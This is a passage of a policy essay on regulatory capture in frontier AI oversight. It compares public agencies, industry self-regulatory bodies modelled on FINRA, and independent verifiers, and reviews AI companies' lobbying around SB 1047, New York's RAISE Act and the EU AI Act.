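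The role of Congress is riskier still, because a vote on a single company's charter is the kind of decision that Stigler expected firms to buy. Senator Daniel Webster, for example, was on the payroll of the Second Bank of the United States during the 1830s fight over renewing its charter. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the conditions in law and leaving individual applications to the authority.

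### Tripartism

The labour and public-interest seats resemble tripartism, an older remedy for capture that the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under tripartism, a public-interest group would have access to all the information that the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and be able to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

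Ayres and Braithwaite started from the view that regulation often works best when the firm and the regulator cooperate, so that the firm complies without being forced and the regulator forgives honest mistakes. Cooperation develops when the same people meet repeatedly and each can reward or punish the other later. These conditions also encourage capture, because a regulator who has grown used to forgiving a firm may keep doing so after it starts to cheat. Moving officials around or giving them less discretion would make both capture and cooperation harder.

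A third-party group can make capture harder. If the regulator ignores a violation, the group can see this in the records and take the firm to court itself. The firm would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Because it might succeed, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role and replace one that had become too friendly with the firm.

A simplified version of the argument shows what it depends on. A firm profits from capture only if

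G > R + n × W,

where G is what it gains from lenient treatment, R is the cost of winning over the regulator, n is the number of groups able to expose the arrangement and W is the cost of winning over each group. Suppose that G is $10 million, R is $4 million and W is $2.5 million. With no groups watching, the firm comes out $6 million ahead. Two groups reduce its profit to $1 million, and with three it loses $1.5 million. But a frontier developer might gain billions of dollars from an early release, and then it could afford to win over any realistic number of groups. Tripartism would protect the public in that case only if at least one group refused at any price.

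A watchdog group that always demands punishment might destroy useful cooperation, a danger that Ayres and Braithwaite recognised. AI adds a security problem, since test results may describe how to attack computer networks, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Security clearances would help, but fewer groups could then compete for the role. Erickson complains that Anthropic's investors fund many advocacy groups, and a watchdog with the same backers as the company adds little protection.

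Jayapal's board seats fall short of full tripartism. A public-interest director would see the company's internal information, but directors normally owe duties to the company and must keep its secrets. The director could object in the boardroom but would not be free to publish the evidence. The certified nonprofits that could test systems and the state attorneys general who could enforce the rules come closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

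### Whether a public body could stay independent

A public regulator would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the developers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic founder, argue that legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements. They also criticise heavy reliance on self-regulation because it does not make companies answer to the public. Defenders of a public body reply that Congress can pay for expertise when it wants to. It already lets federal bank regulators pay more than the ordinary civil service scale, although matching a frontier developer's salaries would be much harder.

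The Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes proposes an AI supervision office modelled on bank oversight in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need 'close supervision'") (Hughes). Teams of examiners would work inside each frontier developer from the early stages of a model's design. They would use scenarios the company had not seen to run stress tests in which staff had to override the system or shut it down. The regulator would then rely less on the company's own account of its safety.

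Working inside a company every day would also expose the examiners to cultural capture. Hughes admits that bank examiners have sometimes come under pressure from banks, or have found risks and failed to act on them. He would hire people who understand the technology and are willing to use their powers, and would move lead examiners to another company after three years, rather than the five allowed at national banks. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect this rotation to reduce useful cooperation somewhat.

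A public regulator is also vulnerable through its funding. If it depends on yearly appropriations, a company can ask its allies in Congress to cut the budget. Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from this by funding it through the Federal Reserve, but in 2025 it reduced the limit on that funding by almost half. Charter fees would avoid the yearly vote, but they would come from the companies under supervision. If four large developers each paid $80 million of an authority's $400 million annual budget, the authority would lose a fifth of its income by revoking one developer's charter.

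Supporters can answer that a compulsory fee differs from a payment to a private auditor because the company cannot choose another overseer. This defence is stronger for AI under Jayapal's plan than for banking, where a bank could switch to a charter with a more lenient regulator. Congress could also fix the authority's total income by law and have the remaining companies make up the difference whenever one lost its charter. Evidence from other industries is needed to judge whether fees would bias an overseer even with these protections.

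The hardest objection is that politicians would control the regulator, and the industry funds politicians too. Khan concedes much of this, writing that money in politics has distorted Congress and that Trump's administration has stopped enforcing laws against the wealthy. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that AI companies need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator the White House controls.

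But presidents can already control AI companies without a new agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. A statute that required published reasons and fixed procedures would at least make such bargains easier to see. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) would not escape politics either, since the president nominates the members of the SEC, which supervises SROs in finance, and would probably have some say over the supervisor of an AI SRO.

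Even an agency that resisted political pressure could lose to the companies in court. Since 2024, American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which helps companies that can pay for long lawsuits. Jayapal would write into the law how existing legal duties apply to AI, instead of leaving judges to work it out case by case. This would leave less room for litigation, but Congress would have to revise the law whenever changes in the technology made it outdated, and the companies could lobby each time.

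## The view that an industry-funded or private body should do the checking

Some technology executives, lawyers and policy researchers want organisations outside government to do most of the checking, either a single body that the AI companies fund together or several private testers that compete for the work. They expect that a government agency would lose its best staff to the developers and follow the president's wishes. Government would still approve the rules or set the standards for testers, and would punish serious violations. This role would distinguish the finished arrangement from the self-policing that Khan and Warren attack, although some of the plans begin with voluntary steps.

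### From Thomas's proposal to the Treasury plan

In April 2026, Mark Thomas proposed a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas is a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House's budget office. He thought competition was preventing safety. Anthropic, for example, had dropped a safety commitment on new models because it saw little sense in keeping it alone while its competitors raced ahead. An SRO would apply the same rules to every company, so a cautious one would not fall behind.

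*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a short summary of the proposal for a self-regulatory organization (SRO), accepts that industry might capture the SRO. But technology companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public cannot see, and an SRO would give the government and outsiders a formal part in making policy. It would not end the lobbying, since the companies could still approach Congress, the White House and the SRO's supervisor.

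Google took up the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's article and calls for a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) with both independent directors and industry representatives on its board. Until the FARO had its own standards, each developer would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check that it had followed the framework. The auditor would work from a standard set of documents. The developer could respond to problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

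A developer that promised little in its framework would easily pass such an audit. Google expects later audits to test models against shared standards but gives no date for the change. The bodies it cites as precedents also have different powers. FINRA can expel a broker from the business, but the American Medical Association is a voluntary association that cannot stop a doctor from practising.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, brought the idea to a wider public on 14 July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and probably funded mostly by industry. At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the United States could soon require models to pass them before release in its market. The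 body would consult developers on its first tests, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them.

The essay calls for independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, based on an interview with Hassabis, adds that independent members would hold the majority. He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

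The words "up to" make 30 days a maximum, so a developer could meet the terms by handing over its model three days before release. Three days may be too few to discover a rare but dangerous behaviour. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear plan for making the scheme compulsory.

People who rarely agree welcomed the proposal. According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and even Sacks said that it had merit and was better than direct government regulation. The companies' support is little evidence of how strict the body would be, because they would also support a lenient one. They also had reason to want it because developers can plan around a predictable test more easily than around a sudden order like the one Anthropic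 had received in June.

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* cited unnamed people who said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would have a larger role in setting safety standards. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan.

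The plan seems to have stalled. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described it as reportedly under consideration. Two weeks later, Gadinis wrote that Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official, so either the plan had changed or one of the accounts is wrong. That same week, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He later announced an "AI force" but gave no details, according to Reuters' *US Treasury secretary could take on AI czar role, source says* (2026). At the end of September, he signed the voluntary accord with six companies, and there is no public sign that he adopted Bessent's plan.

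Bessent himself emphasised liability when he appeared before the House Financial Services Committee in September. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* quotes him telling members that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture". He thought developers would be most careful if they had to pay for the harm they caused. Congress could combine liability with an SRO, but his argument was closer to Huang's and Zuckerberg's.

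### How a supervised SRO would work

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a self-regulatory organization (SRO) would work. Anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) would have to follow the SRO's rules. Only a handful of models on the market reach that threshold. Because the threshold measures the scale of training rather than danger, the SRO's supervisor would later replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas gives the supervisor this job because membership determines who votes on the rules and who bears the cost, so existing members could otherwise set the definition to suit themselves. Google would let the FARO itself write the new definition, which carries the same risk.

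Technical staff would draft the SRO's rules, with help from specialists on loan from the developers, and the board would vote on each rule. A rule would take effect only when the supervisor approved it. Thomas expects an SRO under no pressure to do only the minimum the law requires. The supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate.

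Two existing supervisors each have part of this power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the organisation that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a given matter, but it cannot impose consequences for a poor response. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of any SRO it supervises.

Suppose the supervisor learned that developers were letting their own staff use powerful models that no outsider had tested. It could give the SRO, say, 90 days to propose a rule on internal use. If the SRO proposed only that developers keep a list of such models, the supervisor could reject the proposal and require tests. The developers would foresee this and have a reason to offer a stricter rule themselves. But they would take the threat seriously only if the supervisor had people who could write a competent rule, so the government would still need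 to hire experts.

Under Thomas's plan, a separate group of employees would inspect the developers, from their choice of training data to their monitoring of released models. A model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff would use it. If a developer disputed a violation, the SRO would first seek a settlement that fixed the problem. If that failed, a formal decision would follow, which the developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle violations that called for a large fine or the suspension of a released model.

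Thomas thinks members would support enforcement because each wants its rivals inspected, and each rule costs some developers more than others. That is plausible for a rule that one company already meets and another does not. But if a rule costs every member the same, they share a reason to neglect it, as Carpenter and Moss would expect. In such cases, Thomas would let the supervisor penalise the SRO for failing to enforce its rules, or act against the developer directly.

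FINRA's record suggests that supervision does not always prevent leniency. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but did not label any in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, thought that at least 13 deserved the label.

Thomas would also strengthen the position of safety staff inside the companies. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form a committee across companies and could take warnings straight to the SRO's board. Those who approve safety tests might need a licence from the SRO. An officer who refused to approve a test could take that licence to another developer, and so would depend less on one employer.

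Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them or sit on the board. The supervisor could test foreign open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that American companies may deploy. Public testing would reduce the cost that worries critics of licensing, because a start-up building on a registered model would not have to test it again.

The table compares the three published plans.

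| | Google | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers of models above a training threshold, later a capability test | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Developers of models above a training threshold, later a capability test |
| Who pays | Industry | Mostly industry | Providers of computing power, through a levy |
| First checks | Annual audits of procedure | Voluntary tests up to 30 days before release | Compulsory tests before deployment |
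| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government, agency not named | A new agency built from part of CAISI |

A full SRO would need an act of Congress, and opponents would challenge it in court. American courts limit how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy group that favours free markets, considers FINRA unconstitutional, and a body modelled on it would face the same objection. Thomas tries to avoid the problem by having the supervisor approve every rule and share enforcement power.

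Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. Government agencies could then buy AI only from companies that met the group's standards. He expects companies to join early to shape norms that are likely to last. This incentive is worrying in light of Dickinson's account of how leading companies turn their own procedures into standards, because later developers would have to follow standards the founders chose.

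### Pay, speed and distance from the White House

The clearest advantage of a private body is that it can pay more. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which Congress does not let civil servants earn. He admits that Congress could in theory give an agency higher salaries, industry fees and faster procedures, but says it has never done so. He overlooks the federal bank regulators, which do pay higher salaries, though none pays an examiner close to $1 million. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also runs on fees from the banks it supervises.

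A private body might also act faster than an agency that must follow federal rulemaking procedure. The Washington Examiner made this argument for an SRO a year after publishing a case for abolishing SROs, which called them opaque and unaccountable. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every three months at first. The SRO would save less time if its supervisor reviewed each change carefully, so the law would need to distinguish rules that require approval from technical updates that don't.

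Distance from the White House became a bigger part of the argument in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Under Thomas's plan, the president could not dismiss the SRO's board, but he could dismiss the head of the supervising agency, which would approve the budget and could veto candidates for the board and change the rules. Those powers protect the public from a captured SRO, but they would also give the president ways to influence it.

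Thomas would confine the supervisor to certain subjects, make it give reasons and let courts review its decisions. These limits would hinder a president who wanted to weaken a rule for a favoured company, but would equally hinder a conscientious supervisor trying to strengthen a rule the industry had written for itself.

### Regulatory markets and independent verification

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* proposes that the government decide what outcome it wants and license competing private regulators to achieve it. Regulated companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcome.

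With self-driving cars, for example, the government could set a maximum rate of serious accidents. One private regulator might require more testing at night, and another might monitor every car on the road. After a year or two, the government could compare the accident rates under each regulator.

This comparison would be much harder for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Suppose the developers under a good regulator have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a bad one have a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% under the good regulator and 90% under the bad one. The government could therefore learn very little from a clean record about which regulator was better. It would have to judge them by test results and near misses, and would need experts to interpret both.

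Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would test AI systems but not write the rules, a narrower job than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would have. In July 2026, just after the Slaughter ruling, Andrew Freedman argued for IVOs in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. He runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification.

Freedman concluded from the ruling that no agency can be kept out of politics, and that reformers should instead protect the facts from politics. He separates the technical work of measuring what AI systems can do from the political choice of what to do about it. Accredited IVOs would compete to do the measuring and report to CAISI, which would also run tests and set measurement standards. Elected and accountable institutions would decide how much risk to allow and when to impose a fine or stop a release. Freedman thinks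 this would also avoid the objection that private bodies were exercising government power, because the IVOs would only measure and assess, and the government would make every coercive decision.

He wants the federal government, the states and the public all to be able to use the findings, so that no administration could bury an inconvenient result by ignoring it. This is an advantage over an agency that reports only to the White House, but it depends on the findings being published, and Google would keep audit reports confidential. Some secrecy is unavoidable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that tests of frontier models will produce findings that matter to national security, and that a body with early access to every developer's models would attract foreign spies. One compromise would be to publish whether a model passed and withhold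 the details that would help an attacker.

CAISI is also awkwardly placed to protect facts from politics, because its leaders answer to the commerce secretary. Kahn reported in July that its director had resigned after about three months, and that the centre was thought to have lost influence in struggles within the administration. An administration that disliked the IVOs' results could change the standards they used. Outside experts would probably notice if several testers suddenly had to drop the same test, but they might have no power to restore it.

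### The accounting model

Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that the largest developers already publish safety frameworks, which name the capabilities that would stop a release, and system cards, which describe each model's limits and failures. Some also let outsiders test models early. METR, for example, had a month in spring 2026 to examine unreleased models at four companies. In his view, the industry still lacks a written standard for all developers and a group of independent auditors to verify that each company meets it. California had just registered its first AI auditors, but he asked what standard they were supposed to apply.

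He takes his model from accounting. In 1973 the profession's own organisations founded a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and they ran it like a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that funded it. Its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and took their salaries from a foundation that they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

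This is good evidence that a private standard-setter can become more independent of its industry. It also suggests that the industry may not make the change unprompted, because the reform followed pressure from a public regulator that could withhold something valuable. An AI standards board would need a similar incentive, such as a law that let developers release only models that met a government-recognised standard.

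Auditors who apply independent standards can still depend on the companies they audit. Companies hire and pay their own accounting firms, and in 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a separate board to oversee those firms' audits. Gadinis's plan would have the same problem if each developer chose its own auditor.

Accounting is also easier to check than AI. A standard can tell a company how to record a loan, and an auditor can check the entry against the contract. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the science of testing frontier models is still unsettled and that a certificate can become outdated when the system changes. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run every test it promised without knowing whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model.

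### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

Freedman expects competition to reward the independent verification organizations (IVOs) best at identifying risks. But a developer that chooses its own tester may prefer the one least likely to delay a release. Freedman accepts that companies could abuse competition and that accreditation could become a rubber stamp, but says only that people know how to work on these problems.

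The incentive depends on what the tester stands to lose either way. Leniency pays if

p × F > q × V,

where p is the chance that a strict report drives the client away, F is the profit from that client, q is the chance that the government discovers a lenient report and V is the value of the tester's accreditation. Suppose that F is $10 million, p is 30% and V is $50 million. A strict report then costs the tester $3 million on average. If the government discovers 5% of lenient reports, leniency costs only $2.5 million, so a tester that cares about nothing but money will be lenient. The government would have to discover more than 6% to reverse this.

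The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. A single client might provide a quarter of a tester's income, and the government might hesitate to withdraw accreditation from one of the few organisations able to do the work. CAISI could retest a random sample of models to raise q. The government could also assign testers to developers, so that a developer could not punish a strict tester by switching to another. Testers would then compete for the government's approval, and the system's quality would depend on how well officials could judge their work.

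An SRO with compulsory membership avoids this kind of shopping because developers cannot choose another tester. But its members would still elect part of its board and, under most of the proposals, pay for the SRO, which might let them make their only tester lenient. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding of an AI overseer to the issuer-pays arrangement in credit ratings, which damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

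### Who decides what to measure

Freedman's plan also assumes that officials can separate the facts about AI from the political choices. But deciding which facts to collect is itself a political choice, because officials have no finding to act on if nobody tests for a harm. Google's proposed standards would concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the company is "helping define what counts as an AI problem". Google would deal with jobs, privacy and children's safety through separate laws, outside the new regulator's work. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies feared.

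How testers examine a model can matter as much as what they test it for. Testers might check whether a model can help a beginner plan a cyberattack. The model might succeed in 2 of 100 attempts with ordinary instructions, and in 30 of 100 when the testers give it more time and better tools. Both results would be accurate. If the law allows up to 10 successes in 100 attempts, the model would pass under the first method and fail under the second, even though the testers never decided how much risk is acceptable.

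Under Freedman's plan, Congress or an agency would set the risk thresholds in advance. They could specify the method too, but a method written into law could be out of date within months, so someone with technical knowledge would have to keep revising it. Under Hassabis's plan, the developers would help design the first tests. Their knowledge would be useful, but they could also steer the tests away from their own models' weaknesses.

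To limit this influence, the Council on Foreign Relations proposes that only money from outside the industry fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while the companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Outside money would also have problems, since Congress could cut an appropriation and private donors might have invested in a developer. But writing a definition takes far less computing power than testing a model, so a fairly small public budget might be enough.

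## What AI companies' money has tried to change and what it has achieved

Sacks and Khan both think that AI companies' money buys influence over policy. Sacks expects large developers to seek rules that shut out their rivals, while Khan expects them to try to avoid binding rules altogether. Both expectations can be checked against what the companies have asked governments for and what came of those requests.

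### Two studies of industry influence

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried about weak rules. Companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews, and two of those three experts doubted it mattered. One said developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. The other, an economist, thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a single model could cost a billion dollars.

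The first of these reasons is out of date, since developers now earn billions of dollars a year and have business to protect. A former congressional staffer also said that large companies wanted their existing practices written into law, which is close to Dickinson's mechanism.

The experts thought legislators might weaken rules by exempting particular companies, or by placing duties on the businesses that use a model instead of the developer that trained it. Officials might also fail to enforce the law. One expert recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and said that regulators had left some old rules unenforced online for up to ten years because they did not understand what was happening.

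Besides agenda-setting, lobbying and influence over academics, companies' control of information came up as a channel of influence in nine interviews. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The status of executives and engineers, whose opinions politicians may prefer to those of outside experts, came up in seven interviews, as did influence over the media.

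Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random or approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Ten of the 17 interviews were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, who may be quicker to notice a company lobbying against regulation than one lobbying for a rule that hurts a rival. None of the interviewees suggested that companies were trying to shape the structure of a future regulator, but by July 2026 Google and Hassabis had each published a plan for one.

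In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of influence in news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over the market, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. Two researchers read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Twenty-five articles came from the team's own collection. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act and governments were holding international AI summits.

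The researchers counted 249 instances and found at least one in all but 11 articles. Companies often disregarded existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpreted them in contentious ways. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15 articles).

These arguments fit Khan's expectation better than Sacks's. But the method could easily miss evidence for Sacks's, because it counts lobbying for a law the same as lobbying against one, and none of its 27 mechanisms is specific to companies that ask for a law to burden their rivals.

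The counts also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the team's own collection but in 3% of the Reuters reports. The two readers initially marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they agreed on none. They settled their differences by discussion, which does not show that another team would reach the same counts. Some of the instances are not capture in the usual sense. A company that breaks a copyright law, for example, has not influenced regulation unless officials leave the breach unpunished or change the law to suit the company.

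Neither study can show how often influence changes a rule, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results. Measuring this would require a full list of companies' requests, including the failures, and an estimate of what legislators would have done without those requests. News reports and experts' memories over-represent striking cases. Suppose companies made 200 requests to legislators in a year and got what they wanted in 40 cases, a success rate of 20%. If legislators would have made 30 of those changes anyway, the companies altered the outcome in only ten cases, or 5% of the total.

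### What the companies spend on lobbying

American companies have to report their federal lobbying every quarter. Anthropic (2026) declared $1.56 million for January to March. That amount and OpenAI's roughly $1 million in the same quarter were both company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic's spending rose to $1.97 million and OpenAI's to $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Both companies spent more again in the third quarter.

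Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. The table's third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Its half-year figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

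| Company | Federal lobbying | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July to September |
| Apple | $3.1 million | July to September |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July to September |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July to September |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July to September |
| Google | about $6.5 million | January to June |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | January to June |

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The three figures in the table add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but those would not change the sum of the amounts they declared. POGO may have also included what outside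 lobbying firms reported earning from the companies, which would count some money twice, because a company's own total normally includes its payments to outside firms.

These totals cover lobbying on much more than safety rules. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists export controls, military purchasing, health care, energy and children's safety online. Washington's lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), and that work was similarly varied. The federal reports also leave out lobbying in state capitals and most advertising. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned a trade association that had spent $25 million on a campaign about the benefits of AI.

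In the EU, companies declare their estimated yearly lobbying spending in a public Transparency Register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, added up the digital industry's entries in 2025. The total was about €151 million a year, with Meta spending the most, at about €10 million. This covers all digital policy, so it cannot be compared directly with spending on AI. An expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with the industry.

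Neither American nor European lobbying registers require a company to state which side it took. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, for example, but Anthropic has publicly supported tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China and Nvidia has opposed them. Anthropic also lobbied on distillation, which means training one model on another's output, and it accuses Chinese developers of doing this with Claude. Restrictions on chips and distillation would hold back foreign competitors, which fits Sacks's account, although the companies that want them also cite national security.

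OpenAI's lobbying topics in the third quarter included safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. The advocacy group Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI also backed a June 2026 executive order and worked with the White House on it. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government their models for security testing for up to 30 days before release. Voluntary testing is less restrictive than the licensing regime Sacks fears. An antitrust exemption would help large companies only if they used it to coordinate against smaller ones.

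Companies can also support regulation publicly while paying others to fight it. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and experts in Europe thought that large members had more say in what the associations do. It is therefore risky to infer from a developer's public statements what lobbying it pays for.

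### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. For any model that cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required the developer to take precautions against catastrophes and to be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer over poor precautions even before any harm occurred.

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and limited lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead.

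Legislators made both of the changes Anthropic wanted in August, along with others that softened the bill, and Wiener credited the company's suggestions. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is unusually clear evidence of influence, because the request, the changes and the sponsor's explanation are all public. It is less clear whether the public lost out, since the amended bill would still have required developers to write safety plans and hire outside auditors, and it might have had a better chance of becoming law.

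Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. No large developer had asked him to extend the rules to more models, so he was not simply repeating the industry's argument. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers and imposes lighter duties than SB 1047 would have. The size limit was therefore probably not his only objection to SB 1047. The companies' opposition may have influenced him, and so may prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who had also spoken against the bill.

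Most of the large developers fought SB 1047, which they could afford and which would not have applied to small firms. This is evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's view, but it is little evidence of whether they would fight a rule that cost their rivals more than it cost them. SB 1047 would not have protected them from start-ups, so Stigler would not have expected them to want it.

### New York's RAISE Act

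New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman, was one of its two main sponsors. The bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Technology companies and trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June. She proposed replacing much of the text with language from California's SB 53, and signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. But they also added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and kept a requirement that developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than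 SB 53 requires. The industry got a considerably weaker law than the one legislators had passed, though many of its lobbyists had wanted no law.

Carpenter and Moss's test covers the public interest, the direction of a change and its cause. To apply it to the removal of the release ban, a critic would first have to argue that the ban would have done more good than harm. The ban might have stopped a developer from releasing a model that the developer's own tests had shown to be dangerous. But "unreasonable" is vague, and courts might have settled its meaning only after an accident, when victims could already sue for negligence. The critic's claim is plausible, and evidence about how developers decide on releases could support or overturn it.

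The direction of the change is easier to establish. Developers had a clear interest in losing the ban, and the amendments gave them that.

Whether lobbying caused the changes is the hardest question to answer, because nobody has published evidence of what Hochul would have done if no company had lobbied her. She asked for the changes after months of lobbying, and they brought the law closer to what the companies preferred. But copying California also spared companies from following two sets of rules, which a governor might want without any pressure. About a week before she signed, President Trump had also issued an order that threatened states with lawsuits over their AI laws.

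This evidence is consistent with capture but does not prove it. It would be capture only in the broad sense, because New York did not yet have an AI regulator.

### The EU's code of practice and technical standards

European companies tried to change the EU's AI Act itself before turning to the documents that put it into practice. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing-power threshold for stricter duties. The French developer Mistral lobbied for an exemption that would have covered it. In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for developers of general-purpose models. The final act kept binding duties for these models but relaxed some of them for open-source developers, so the companies got part of what they asked for.

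The act left much of the detail to a code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts led the drafting from September 2024 to July 2025, with almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Developers attended the general meetings and also had their own workshops with the experts, and campaign groups complained that they did not get the same access. The workshops made practical sense because only the developers knew in detail how they tested their models, and they would have to follow the code.

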